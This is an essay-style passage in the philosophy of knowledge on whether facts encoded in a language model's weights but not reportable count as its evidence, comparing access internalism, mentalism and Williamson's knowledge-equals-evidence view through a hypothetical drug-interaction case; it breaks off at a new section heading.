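# Do facts a neural network encodes but cannot report count as its evidence? Access internalism and evidential externalism

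## What evidence is, and what a trained network stores

In the theory of knowledge, an agent's evidence is whatever bears on whether a proposition is true and is available for the agent to reason from. Philosophers disagree about what "available" means. Access internalism says that something is an agent's evidence only if the agent can become aware of it by reflection alone. Evidential externalism says that an agent's evidence can depend on facts the agent cannot discover by reflection. The dispute was originally about humans, who forget things and misjudge their own minds, but it now also applies to artificial neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots. Training leaves a good deal of information in these networks that they fail to state when asked. Whether that information is part of a network's evidence depends partly on what it takes to have evidence and partly on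 what the network contains.

### Evidence and having it

Outside philosophy, evidence usually means physical objects, such as those a detective collects. Philosophers have instead proposed that evidence consists of sense data, known propositions or current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) suggests that their accounts differ because they want evidence to play several roles at once. The role that matters here is justification, in which evidence affects what an agent is justified in believing or, as many would put it, what it is reasonable for the agent to believe.

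A fact can justify a belief only for someone who has that fact as evidence. Beddor's *Prospects for Evidentialism* gives the example of a tree with 52 rings. The rings are excellent evidence that the tree is 52 years old, but Clara has never examined the tree or heard anything about it, so they do nothing to justify her in believing this. She lacks evidence possession, the relation an agent must stand in to a fact for it to be part of the agent's evidence.

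Clara's case is easy because the fact is nowhere in her head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes a harder one. Fifteen years ago a person heard from a reliable source that a newscaster called Mick Stuppagin almost always gets the news wrong. The testimony is still in her long-term memory, but she cannot recall it. When someone asks her about Mick, she reasons that most newscasters are reliable and concludes that he is too. If her evidence includes every mental state she has stored, she has strong evidence against her conclusion, and her belief is unjustified even if she is blameless. If it includes only what she is currently thinking about, it excludes the testimony, but it also excludes the support for many of her ordinary beliefs. A common internalist account lies between these and counts as evidence whatever she could easily bring to mind by reflecting.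 No amount of reflection brings up the testimony, so on this account she is justified in trusting Mick.

Justification depends on an agent's total evidence. If an item that a network encodes but cannot report counts as evidence, that single item can change what the network is justified in believing. When a man says his name is Fritz, that is normally reason enough to believe him, but not once we learn that he is a pathological liar. Philosophers say that the new evidence defeats the old. Evidence can also support a belief that the agent holds for a different reason. Beddor's Holmes, for example, has good evidence against the butler but reaches his verdict by reading tea leaves. So even if a network possesses a piece of evidence, its answer may not be based on it.

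### Which externalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes two kinds of internalism. On access internalism, justification depends on what a thinker can reach by reflection. On mentalism, it depends only on the thinker's mental states, whether or not the thinker can reflect on them. The two views can disagree about a memory that nobody can retrieve, since it is out of reach but may well be a mental state. Access usually means possible access. An older version of the entry gives the example of a woman who learned at school that Illinois was Lincoln's home state, but is hardly aware now of the basis on which she knows it. Sensible internalists therefore require only that she could become aware of some essential part of that basis.

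*Evidential Internalism and Evidential Externalism* (Fratantonio 2019) defines internalism differently, as the view that an agent's evidence depends only on mental states that guarantee nothing about the outside world. Suppose Gary sees two bananas in a bowl, while Barry, a brain in a vat, only seems to see them. Internalists in this sense say that the two have the same evidence, and externalists deny it. The externalism that matters for neural networks is broader, because the disputed facts are inside the system and the question is whether it must be able to access them by reflection for them to count as its evidence. The best-known externalist theory, Timothy Williamson's thesis that an agent's evidence is all and only what it knows (E=K), is externalist in both senses.

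Externalism about evidence is different from externalism about justification. The standard example of the latter is reliabilism, which says roughly that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whatever evidence the believer has. Fratantonio stresses that the two debates are independent. An externalist about evidence can hold that justification depends entirely on evidence, and a reliabilist can hold that evidence consists only of experiences. The two issues are easy to confuse in the case of language models, because training makes many of a model's answers reliable. On some theories, that reliability might be enough to justify an answer, but it doesn't follow that the encoded facts behind the answer are evidence the model has.

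### How a fact gets into the weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that engineers train a language model by giving it text in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words) and having it compute, at each point, the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions, over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Nobody enters the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but weights that carry some information about where the tower stands predict sentences about it better than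 weights that don't. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers then turns the text predictor into a chatbot.

After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. When a user types a question, the network converts it into lists of numbers, and each layer transforms them in turn. The network computes these temporary values, called activations, anew for each question. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

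A fact can influence a model's answer in two ways. A user might paste in a leaflet that warns against combining two medicines. The warning is then in the context window, the text the model is currently processing, and the model can quote it until the conversation ends. Or the warning might have appeared in the training text, in which case it influences the answer only through the weights it helped to shape. Almost all the puzzles about evidence arise from facts in the weights.

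It is fair to say that a network's weights "store" such facts, but the word misleads if it suggests that each fact has its own location where one could look it up. Lemley and Cooper (2026) defend the word in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, which asks whether a model can legally count as a copy of a book it was trained on. They note that one can point to the ones and zeros that make up a text file, whereas even the people who built a model typically can't say which facts it retains or where. The weights determine how probable each continuation of a prompt is. Lemley and Cooper also caution that a commercial chatbot combines a model with other software, including filters, so a fact may not appear on the screen even though the model itself would have produced it.

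Facts in the weights are nonetheless definite enough for researchers to alter. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This is very different from looking up a sentence in a database, because a single edit changed answers to questions that never mentioned the tower's city.

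A model does not acquire a fact all at once. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers added invented facts to a model's training text. The model's knowledge of a fact built up through many tiny updates and gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the ability to recall a fact and the ability to recognise it emerge at different points in training. It also cites earlier work in which training a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A". The question of whether a model has learned a fact may therefore have no single answer.

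### Contained, used, available

To find out whether a model encodes a fact it doesn't state, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. Such probes do well above chance. But the probe is not part of the model, and Millière and Buckner warn that its success shows only that the information is present. To show that the model relies on the information, researchers have to interfere with it. Millière and Buckner cite a study of grammar in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to their subjects.

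Agolli (2026) expands this gap into a threefold distinction in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a paper about AI agents that check their own work. An epistemically akratic agent believes something while judging that it isn't justified in believing it. Agolli says that a system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. The system *uses* information if the information actually shapes which conclusions the system reaches and which of them it keeps when challenged. Information is *available* to the system's self-assessment if it actually shapes the system's judgments about whether its own conclusions are justified.

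Agolli argues that a language model can be sensitive to its own errors without being able to use that sensitivity when it assesses itself. With people, it is natural to assume that self-assessment can draw on any such sensitivity. Agolli concedes that no study has yet shown the full pattern in a working system. The existing experiments concern whether a model's answers are correct, but the argument requires a signal of whether its reasoning was sound.

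Agolli thinks there is reason to count an internal state among an agent's grounds if it represents whether a step of reasoning succeeded and already guides what the agent revises. Excluding such a state merely because self-assessment cannot draw on it requires a further restriction on evidence possession. Access internalism is one source of such a restriction, so Agolli's remark mainly identifies what internalists have to defend rather than refuting them. Agolli also holds that reliability acquired through training would not establish possession.

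### The interaction case

Suppose that a language model's weights encode the fact that two medicines, A and B, interact dangerously. A user asks whether it is safe to take them together, nothing in the context window mentions the danger, and the model answers that it is safe. The interaction is then a latent fact, meaning that researchers can recover it from the model's weights or activations, but the model does not state it when asked directly. The case has three variants, which differ in what other effects the encoded fact has.

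In the stored-only variant, a probe recovers the interaction, but nothing the model outputs or does draws on it. Deleting the information would leave every answer and recommendation unchanged. Something similar happens in real models. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing one fact into a model's weights, followed by ten more. When the later facts took the form of repeated statements, the model still answered questions about the original fact in fewer than one case in ten, compared with nearly half when the later facts came as varied examples. Yet even after the model stopped answering those questions, it could still assign a statement of the original fact a higher probability than before training. The match is loose, since a raised probability already slightly affects what the model might write.

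In the used-but-not-reportable variant, the encoded fact affects how the model responds to objections. Suppose the user objects that a friend was told to avoid the combination. The model stands by its answer for harmless pairs of medicines, but it backs down for A and B because of the encoded interaction. When the user asks why, the model mentions the friend or the general value of caution, and never the interaction. In Agolli's terms, the model contains and uses the information, but the information is not available to its self-assessment.

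In the variant where another question elicits the fact, the model says that A and B are safe together but names B when the user asks for a list of A's interactions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained small language models on the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". One model completed these sentences correctly 99.5% of the time but scored zero when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Training it four times as long did not help. A second model, trained earlier on unrelated facts in five formats, received the same training on the new capitals and got 97.7% of the list entries right.

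The model that failed on the list had still learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced the internal state that the list entry produces just before the answer with the one that the familiar sentence produces, accuracy on the list rose from zero to 96.3%. Their experiment is the reverse of the hypothetical, in which the model succeeds on the list and fails on the direct question, and they caution that larger models with more varied training may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a model's access to a fact can depend on the elicitation condition, the situation or question that calls on it to use the information. This makes it hard to classify a fact simply as used or unused, because the model uses it for one request and not for another.

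The forgetful viewer of Mick Stuppagin is the closest human parallel to a network that encodes a fact it cannot report. But she once had the testimony in mind and believed it, while a network may never have had the fact about A and B in mind or believed it. It is also disputed whether encoding a fact amounts to believing or knowing it.

The answer matters because people judge what an agent ought to believe, and often what it ought to do, by its evidence. Two models might both call the combination safe and differ only in that one encodes the interaction, in the stored-only way. Many philosophers accept evidentialism, the view that agents with the same evidence are justified in believing the same things. If neither model can reach the interaction by reflection, an access internalist will say that they have the same evidence and that their answers are therefore equally reasonable (assuming that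 models have beliefs to justify at all). An evidential externalist can say that the model that encodes the interaction has evidence against its own answer. The disagreement also affects advice, because the expected value of recommending the two medicines together depends on how probable harm is, and that probability depends on which facts count as the model's evidence.

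## The case for limiting evidence to what an agent can reflect on

How much access internalism excludes from an agent's evidence depends on what counts as reflection. *A Note Concerning Justification and Access*, which criticises the view, takes reflection to cover reasoning, introspection and memory of what one learned by those means. Looking something up or asking a colleague does not count. So a pharmacist who could find a drug interaction in a reference book within a minute does not yet have it as evidence, and neither does a chatbot that could find it with a web search.

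### How much access, and to what

Suppose the pharmacist learned years ago that A and B interact, and a customer asks about them while she is thinking about something else. If evidence requires actual access, the interaction is not part of her evidence until she thinks of it. If potential access is enough, it has been part of her evidence all along, provided that she would recall it on reflection.

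Access internalists also disagree about whether an agent needs access only to the evidence, or also to the fact that it supports a belief. The pharmacist might remember that A slows the breakdown of B in the liver without realising that this makes the combination dangerous. William Alston held that people have access to their grounds but not to whether those grounds are adequate. On his view, she has evidence against the combination but fails to appreciate it. Roderick Chisholm thought that people can also work out by reflection whether their grounds are adequate. If evidence requires this further access, what she remembers counts against the combination only if she could recognise the danger by thinking about it.

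An example in *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee 2001), used there for a wider purpose, suggests a position between these two. An expert and a novice birdwatcher get the same good look at a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one. The expert needs to know what woodpeckers look like, but she doesn't need any opinion about what justifies what. Similarly, the pharmacist is missing a further fact about medicines, not a theory of evidence.

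Reflection can also take more or less effort. *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (Perrine 2018) discusses Kevin McCain's example of Sara, who is in her thirties. Her memory contains the information that it rained on the third of March when she was three, but she would need years of training and therapy to recall it. If evidence may take any amount of effort to recall, Sara already has evidence about the weather that day. Most internalists want to avoid this result, so they need to limit how much effort reflection may take.

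### Feldman on having evidence

Richard Feldman addressed this problem in his 1988 paper "Having Evidence". As Perrine explains, Feldman defines a person's total possible evidence as all the information stored in her mind, including experiences and beliefs she isn't thinking about. The evidence she possesses is the part that is both available and acceptable. By "acceptable" he means acceptable by epistemic standards, which presumably rules out beliefs she has no good reason to hold, but he says very little about it. Availability is the main restriction, because on Feldman's account information is available to her only if she is currently thinking of it.

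He wanted some restriction because of memories like Sara's. If storing a fact were enough to possess it as evidence, Sara would be justified in believing that it rained that day, although she has no more idea than anyone else whether it did. Her case shows that storage is not enough, but it gives no reason to exclude things she could recall in a second.

Perrine argues that limiting a person's evidence to what she is currently thinking of has absurd results. A person in a dreamless sleep still knows where she lives and that she is over 18. But if knowledge requires justification, and justification depends on the evidence she is currently thinking of, she knows neither. She would know little more when awake, since at any given moment she is thinking about almost nothing that she knows. Feldman could say that she knows these things in a dispositional sense. Perrine replies that our ordinary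 talk of knowledge shows no sign of two senses, because finding out what someone was experiencing at a given time rarely changes our view of what she knew then. And if dispositional knowledge is real knowledge, then on Feldman's account much knowledge is unjustified, which evidentialists deny is possible.

McCain's own, more moderate account counts stored information as available evidence on a question if the person is disposed to bring it to mind when she reflects on that question. This includes the sleeper's memory of her address but excludes Sara's memory. Perrine objects with the example of Ray, a prejudiced scholar who has run rigorous studies that support one of his conclusions. When Ray thinks about the conclusion, only his prejudices come to mind, though he could summarise the studies if someone asked. Yet his memories of the studies seem to be part of his evidence.

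One could repair the account by requiring only that the agent be able to bring the information to mind through reflection. Perrine describes Hal, whose disabilities leave him unable to follow a train of thought. If someone asks where his sister lives, Hal remembers visiting her in Nashville and answers correctly. But because he cannot reflect on the question, the repaired account implies that he has no evidence about where she lives whenever he is thinking of something else. A similar worry applies to animals and infants.

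### Mentalism

Mentalism avoids these difficulties by dropping the requirement of access. Feldman and Conee defend it as the thesis that if two possible individuals are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. The relevant mental states can include stored beliefs as well as conscious experiences. A belief's reliability or external origin affects its justification only if it also makes a mental difference. In *A New Problem for Internalism*, Carmichael counts mentalism among the weakest forms of internalism.

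A mentalist still has to say which stored states are evidence. Alvin Goldman objected that a disposition to produce conscious states can't be enough. A train passenger who has just woken up need only open his eyes to see the landscape, but with his eyes shut he isn't justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee agree about the passenger, but say he has only the potential to acquire evidence, whereas someone who saw the landscape earlier and remembers it is already in a state that stores evidence about it.

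Goldman also raised the problem of forgotten sources, which is especially relevant to neural networks because a model can retain a fact without any record of where it came from. Sally still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten that she read it in the *New York Times*. Feldman and Conee think that other things in her mind may justify her belief, such as her knowledge that vegetables are generally healthy or that her memory for such matters is good. They doubt that it would be justified without such support. In a second version of the example, her source was an unreliable tabloid. Feldman and Conee say that this prevents her from knowing that broccoli is healthy, but that her belief is as reasonable as in the first version, because nothing in her mind now reflects the difference in source. By the same reasoning, the quality of a model's training text would not by itself make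 the model's present beliefs justified or unjustified.

### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, is a standard example in favour of internalism. Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour concludes that the belief is unjustified despite its reliable source.

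Goldman, a reliabilist, accepted the verdict and tried to explain it without internalism. He said Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign of it by now. Since Norman has noticed none, he has good reason to think he lacks the power, and this undermines his belief. Smithies (2012), in *Moore’s Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, replies that we can suppose Norman's power has never had occasion to operate before. Norman then has no past experience to reason from, and his belief still seems unjustified.

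Some philosophers dispute the example itself. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that the example treats a person's perspective as easy to separate from his psychological processes. This objection seems to apply especially well to neural networks, where it is unclear which parts would belong to the model's point of view and which would be mere machinery.

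Even if BonJour is right about Norman, the example counts much more against reliabilism than against evidential externalism. An externalist who thinks justification depends on evidence can say that Norman has no evidence about the President, only a belief that came to him. A better test would be a man whose brain stores a detailed record of the President's movements that he cannot consciously recall, though it is much less obvious what to say about him.

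### The deceived subject

Descartes imagined a demon who deceives someone about everything around her. In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used this demon to argue against reliabilism (Egeland Harouny 2020, *Internalism and the Nature of Justification*). The demon's victim has experiences just like ours and reasons as carefully as we do. Her beliefs about the world are false and her ways of forming them are unreliable, yet she seems just as reasonable as we are. If evidence is what makes beliefs reasonable, it is natural to conclude that she has the same evidence we do.

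Timothy Williamson replies that the victim is blameless but not justified. She has an excuse for her false beliefs, and people need excuses only when they have failed to meet a standard. She also has less evidence than we do, since we know many things about our surroundings and she does not. In *Should Knowledge Come First?* (2014), Williamson refuses to limit evidence to what a sceptic would accept. Egeland Harouny notes that Peter Unger had already argued in 1975 that the demon destroys the victim's justification along with her knowledge.

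However, calling the victim blameless does not explain why some of a victim's false beliefs are more reasonable than others. Feldman and Conee describe Hilary, a recently abducted brain in a vat, who falsely believes that he ate oatmeal for breakfast yesterday. In one version, his memory is faint and he has no idea why he would have eaten something so distasteful. In another, the memory is vivid and the breakfast is typical for him. The belief is clearly more reasonable in the second version, although the deception is the same in both. Williamson can accommodate this, because even a brain in a vat may know how vivid a memory seems. But then Hilary's knowledge of his own mind explains part of the case, and his blamelessness explains only the rest.

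The argument has a more basic limitation for neural networks, because it compares subjects who are internally alike but live in different worlds. A model that encodes the interaction and one that doesn't are internally different. A mentalist can therefore agree that the demon's victim has the same evidence as we do and still say that the two models have different evidence. The example supports access internalism only if the victim is as reasonable as we are because she can't tell her situation from ours, and not because her mental states are the same as ours. Both are true of her, so the example can't show which of them makes her as reasonable as we are.

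### The demand for guidance

One argument for this limit is that evidence must be able to guide an agent's beliefs. The pharmacist can't take account of a drug interaction she can't bring to mind, so it seems unfair to fault her for overlooking it. In the traditional version of this argument, justification means fulfilling one's duties as a believer, and nobody can have a duty to follow evidence she can't detect.

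Feldman and Conee report Alston's point that this argument implies more than most internalists want to accept. Someone who is aware of an experience but can't tell which beliefs it supports is equally unable to regulate her beliefs by it. So if guidance requires access to evidence, it also requires access to what the evidence supports, and Alston thought that few people could meet this requirement. Feldman and Conee agree that the requirement is implausible, but they avoid it by denying that justification depends on duties of this kind. In their view, having the right evidence is enough for justification, even for people who have no idea which evidence justifies which beliefs.

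Smithies also holds that people can have justification for things they are unable to believe. Drugs or mental illness might leave someone unable to believe what she has good reason to believe, but this only excuses her and does not remove her justification. He cites Feldman's comparison with chefs, who ought to make delicious food however badly they cook. Internalists can use the comparison to answer the charge that they demand too much of ordinary believers. But it also weakens the argument from guidance, because if people can have justification they are unable to use, then being unable to use a stored fact is a poor reason to deny that it is part of their evidence.

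The argument is weaker still in the variant of the interaction case where the model uses the encoded interaction but cannot report it, because the interaction then guides how the model responds to objections. An internalist can insist that evidence must guide beliefs through reflection, but this does not follow from the need for guidance, and it is close to the claim Agolli asks internalists to defend.

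### Believing what one judges unjustified

Smithies offers another argument, which starts from a puzzle of G. E. Moore's and doesn't rely on Norman or the demon. It is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", even though both parts could be true. Smithies thinks it is equally irrational to believe "It is raining, but I don't have justification to believe that it is raining", or to believe that it is raining while leaving open whether one has justification to believe it.

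To explain this, he proposes that justification is always accessible. If J*p* means that an agent has justification to believe *p*, his thesis has two parts:

- J*p* if and only if JJ*p*
- not-J*p* if and only if J(not-J*p*)

An agent has justification to believe something if and only if she has justification to believe that she has such justification, and she lacks it if and only if she has justification to believe that she lacks it.

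Smithies argues for each part by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction. Suppose an agent has justification to believe *p* but lacks justification to believe that she has it. Smithies assumes that for any proposition there is exactly one attitude that she has justification to take: belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. So she must have justification to believe *p* while disbelieving, or suspending judgment on, the claim that she has justification to believe it. Smithies says that nobody can have justification for such a combination, because it would be irrational to hold. So if she has justification to believe *p*, she also has justification to believe that she has it.

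This primarily concerns justification, but it has consequences for evidence. Suppose that the latent interaction defeats a model's justification for believing that A and B are safe, while everything the model can reflect on suggests that its belief is justified. Then the model would have justification to believe "I have justification to believe that they are safe", and also to deny or doubt that they are safe. Smithies's thesis rules this out. He concludes more generally that justification must depend on mental states open to introspection. His notion of access is unusual, though, because it requires only that the agent have justification for the higher-order belief, not that she be able to form it or even have the concepts it involves.

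Several philosophers reject the premise that rationality forbids believing something while believing that it isn't rational to believe it. *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) argues that this combination is sometimes rational. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, say that counterexamples to a ban on such states are pervasive and have several sources. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, finds that such bans conflict with a wide range of theories of justification, including the evidentialism that many internalists accept.

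*A Note Concerning Justification and Access* uses the example of William to illustrate the conflict. William has good but misleading evidence for a false theory of justification, which implies that he is justified in believing something for which he has too little evidence. If justification depends on evidence, William has justification to believe that he is justified in believing it, even though he isn't. Smithies would have to say that evidence can never adequately support a mistaken theory of justification, but it is hard to see why it couldn't support one.

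The same paper grants that the attitudes clash but disputes the explanation. A parent may have enough justification to fill a bowl with ice cream and enough to fill it with pickles, but it would be irrational of him to intend both. Perhaps, then, one attitude can make another irrational even if the agent has justification for each. The analogy is imperfect, because the parent has two permissible options, whereas Smithies is looking for the single most reasonable attitude. A more damaging objection is that Smithies's reasoning would also support an implausibly strong requirement. It seems just as irrational, as Smithies accepts, to believe something while regarding it as an open question whether one knows it. By parallel reasoning, an agent would have justification to believe something only if she had justification to believe that she was in a position to know it, to know that she knew it,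 and so on indefinitely. Yet people plausibly know things without being in a position to have all of this higher-order knowledge, and someone who realised this would not lose justification for everything she believes. The objection relies on Williamson's argument that knowledge has limits of this kind, and Smithies disputes its bearing on his thesis.

Carmichael also objects to the conclusion that people can know by reflection what they are justified in believing. Suppose someone looks at a tree in a college quad but suspends judgment about whether it is there. If she can learn by reflection alone that she is justified in believing it is there, she can come to believe it for that reason instead of because she sees it. She would then know by reflection alone that there is a tree in the quad, which seems absurd. To show that such a basis could justify her belief, Carmichael points out that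 if we learn that a neighbour is justified in believing there is a rabbit in her yard, we gain some reason to believe it too. But we gain that reason because we lack the neighbour's evidence. The person looking at the tree already has the relevant experience, so it is less clear that her reflection gives her a new and independent reason.

### The interaction case

If access has to be actual, as Feldman holds, the interaction is not part of the model's evidence in any of the three variants until the model retrieves it. The model never retrieves it in the stored-only variant. In the used-but-not-reportable variant, the encoded fact affects whether the model backs down, but the model never considers the fact. In the variant where another question elicits the fact, the model retrieves it by naming B in a list of A's interactions. Its answer is then in the context window, and the model can reason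 from it as it can from any other text. Until then, the model is like the pharmacist whose mind is on something else, if putting a fact into words is the model's counterpart to thinking of it.

A dispositional version of access internalism may admit the fact in this last variant even before the model writes the list, because a single request is enough to bring it out. Much depends on how the version is worded. McCain's account would exclude the fact, since the model is not disposed to bring up the interaction when it considers whether A and B are safe together. The model is rather like Ray, who can summarise his studies on request but doesn't think of them when he considers his conclusion. If a version requires only the ability to bring up the interaction, the question is whether the model could make the request itself. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might list A's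 interactions without prompting, which looks a good deal like reflection. If it can produce the list only when a user asks for it, it needs crucial help from outside. In the other two variants, reflection does not bring up the interaction, so the fact cannot be admitted this way.

For a mentalist, the verdict depends on whether weights realise mental states. If the weights that encode the interaction amount to a stored belief, a model with them differs mentally from a model without them, and the two may differ in what they are justified in believing. That could be true even in the stored-only variant, though the case for calling the encoding a belief is weaker there because it makes no difference to anything the model says or does. If the weights are only machinery for producing mental states when a question arrives, the model is more like Goldman's train passenger, who has yet to open his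 eyes. But the passenger has to take in new information about the landscape, whereas a request for a list adds nothing about the interaction that the network didn't already encode. Storage is therefore the better comparison in the variant where such a request draws the interaction out. A mentalist might also identify mental states with activations instead of weights, and then the interaction could be part of the model's mind only while the model was processing something that called it up.

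*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) applies a stricter internalism to language models in general, on which evidence consists of mental states that the agent can access. Hila compares language models to someone who believes in transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, because mathematicians do. Such a person relies on a trustworthy source but lacks the reflective justification that comes from understanding the proof. Language models likewise reliably transmit truths that people have already justified, but they have no access to the reasons their output is well founded. Hila grants them something like what Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes without any such reasons.

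On this view, a model would lack reflective justification even when it correctly warned a user about A and B. Hila argues for this mainly by describing how networks learn and noting that models hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. Hallucinations show that a model is sometimes unreliable, but an unreliable agent can still have access to its reasons, as people with poor memories often do. The fact that a model has lost track of its sources isn't decisive either, since Sally has too. The idea that models only transmit existing justifications does not fit a model that works out a new proof. Hila may still be right that models cannot reflect on the grounds for what they produce, but establishing that would take experiments on the models themselves.

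## The case for evidence as what an agent knows

Timothy Williamson holds that an agent's evidence is all and only what it knows (E=K). On this view, the agent need not be able to identify its evidence by reflection. In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson motivates this kind of view with the example of Holocaust deniers. If evidence consisted of a person's own mental states, or of whatever he takes for granted, the beliefs of a sufficiently consistent and blinkered denier might be well supported by his evidence. Yet he has no evidence that the Holocaust never happened, and his claim is improbable even on the evidence he does have. Most of the relevant evidence is public, and introspection is a poor way to learn about history. An internalist could reply that most deniers have read and heard plenty that counts against their claim, and could recall it if they tried.

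### Williamson's three steps

The argument for E=K has three premises: all evidence is propositional, all propositional evidence is knowledge, and all knowledge is evidence.

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that medicines A and B interact. Williamson thinks evidence must be propositional because of how we use it. We rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, look for the hypothesis that best explains it, and take it as given when we work out how probable a hypothesis is. A knife can't rule out a hypothesis because it isn't inconsistent with anything, but the proposition that a suspect's fingerprints are on the handle is inconsistent with his claim that he never touched it. On this view, a neural network's weights are not evidence, because they are numbers, which are neither true nor false, so at most the facts they encode are evidence.

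The second premise adds two requirements, truth and knowledge. Evidence has to be true because false evidence would rule out some true hypotheses. The agent also has to have access to it, and Williamson takes knowledge to be the obvious form of access. He argues that justified true belief isn't enough, using an example that Hughes reports in *Consistency and Evidence*. You watch a video of someone drawing balls from a bag, putting each one back before drawing the next. Every ball so far has been red. There has been one more draw, but you haven't seen the result. You correctly infer that this ball was red too. Your belief is justified and true, but Williamson says that it isn't knowledge. It also seems consistent with your evidence that the last ball was black. If so, the proposition that it was red isn't part of your evidence.

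Hughes replies with a variation in which you do see the last draw. Unknown to you, someone has swapped the bag for one that contains hundreds of black balls disguised as red ones and one that is really red. By luck, you draw the one that is really red. You don't know that the ball was red, because you would have believed the same of a disguised black one. But Hughes finds it natural to say that your evidence is inconsistent with the ball's being black, which suggests that your evidence includes the proposition that it was red. He doesn't think this refutes E=K, which might still be the simplest and most elegant theory. But if he is right about the case, judgments about consistency no longer favour knowledge over a lucky true belief.

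The third premise is that all knowledge is evidence. If you know something, you can use it to assess other claims. Some philosophers would restrict evidence to what a person learns in an especially basic way, such as perception or introspection. Williamson objects that the evidence for the Holocaust consists of all sorts of historical facts. He makes a similar point about science in *Knowledge First* (2014), where he says that the evidence for a well-confirmed theory is usually on the public record and does not consist of facts about what scientists are currently experiencing.

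### Probability on one's evidence

E=K fits easily with probability theory. Let K stand for the conjunction of everything an agent knows. The probability of a hypothesis *h* on the agent's evidence is then its probability conditional on K:

P(*h* | K) = P(*h* and K) / P(K)

Williamson illustrates this with a whole number picked at random from 1 to 100. The hypothesis that the number is odd has probability 1/2. You then learn from a completely reliable device that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 possibilities, of which 25 are odd, so the probability rises to 25/26, or about 96%. Next you learn that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50. By itself, this would also have made the probability 25/26. But only 50 fits both descriptions, so the probability that the number is odd drops to zero.

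Williamson uses the example to warn against thinking of evidence as weights on scales, where two items that each favour a hypothesis must favour it more together. The example also shows why it can matter so much whether a single latent fact is part of a model's evidence, because one more known fact can make a very probable hypothesis impossible.

Since knowledge is always true, the propositions in K cannot contradict one another. This is an advantage over theories that allow false evidence, because probabilities conditional on a contradiction are undefined. But true evidence can still mislead. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime, her guilt may be very probable given what the detectives know about the fingerprints and the witnesses' statements. Similarly, a model that doesn't know about the interaction might have evidence that strongly supports its false answer that A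 and B are safe together.

### Evidence as what we infer from

If evidence and knowledge are the same thing, it is odd that we have a separate word for each. Bird (2018), in *Evidence and Inference*, explains the separate words by the purpose of evidence. People collect evidence to draw conclusions from it, and they want those conclusions to be knowledge. Bird therefore proposes that a proposition is part of someone's evidence if and only if she can gain knowledge by inference from it.

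Bird defends each half of this definition. Evidence must be able to support knowledge, because it is true and justifies what we properly infer from it. And whatever can support knowledge must be evidence. Otherwise, it would be unclear why anyone should care about evidence, since a person whose evidence didn't support her claim at all could reply that she had inferred it from something else just as good.

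To get from this definition to E=K, Bird needs two further principles. The first, which is hard to deny, is that a person can gain knowledge by inference from what she knows. The second is that she can't gain knowledge by inference from a premise she doesn't know. Philosophers widely accept that nobody gains knowledge by relying on a false or unjustified premise, and Bird thinks the best explanation is that a person has to know a premise to gain knowledge from it.

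Federico Luzzi's example of Ingrid challenges this second principle. Ingrid hears the television and infers that her housemate Humphrey is in the lounge, and therefore in the house. Humphrey had turned it on to trick her and gone elsewhere, but he has absent-mindedly wandered back into the lounge for a few seconds. She doesn't know that he is in the lounge. But he is agoraphobic and hardly ever goes out, so Luzzi thinks she does know that he is in the house. Bird changes the case so that she reasons from the false belief that Humphrey is watching television. He finds it clear that she would not then know that he was in the house, and implausible that her knowledge should depend on which of two such similar beliefs she started from. This sets one intuition against another, and Bird claims only that Luzzi's isn't strong enough to overturn the principle.

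Other critics give examples in which the premise is false. A scientist reads a value of 8.85419 off an instrument that isn't accurate to that many digits, and concludes that a theory predicting 8.1 is wrong. She seems to know the theory is wrong even if the reading is slightly off. Bird replies that she also knows the value is above 8.8, which supports the same conclusion in the same way. He thinks real inferences seldom start from one precise proposition. Someone who picks up a thesis and judges that it will take more than two days to read is relying on several rough impressions of its length at once. Neural networks seem similar, since many activations contribute to each output.

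### Logins's objections

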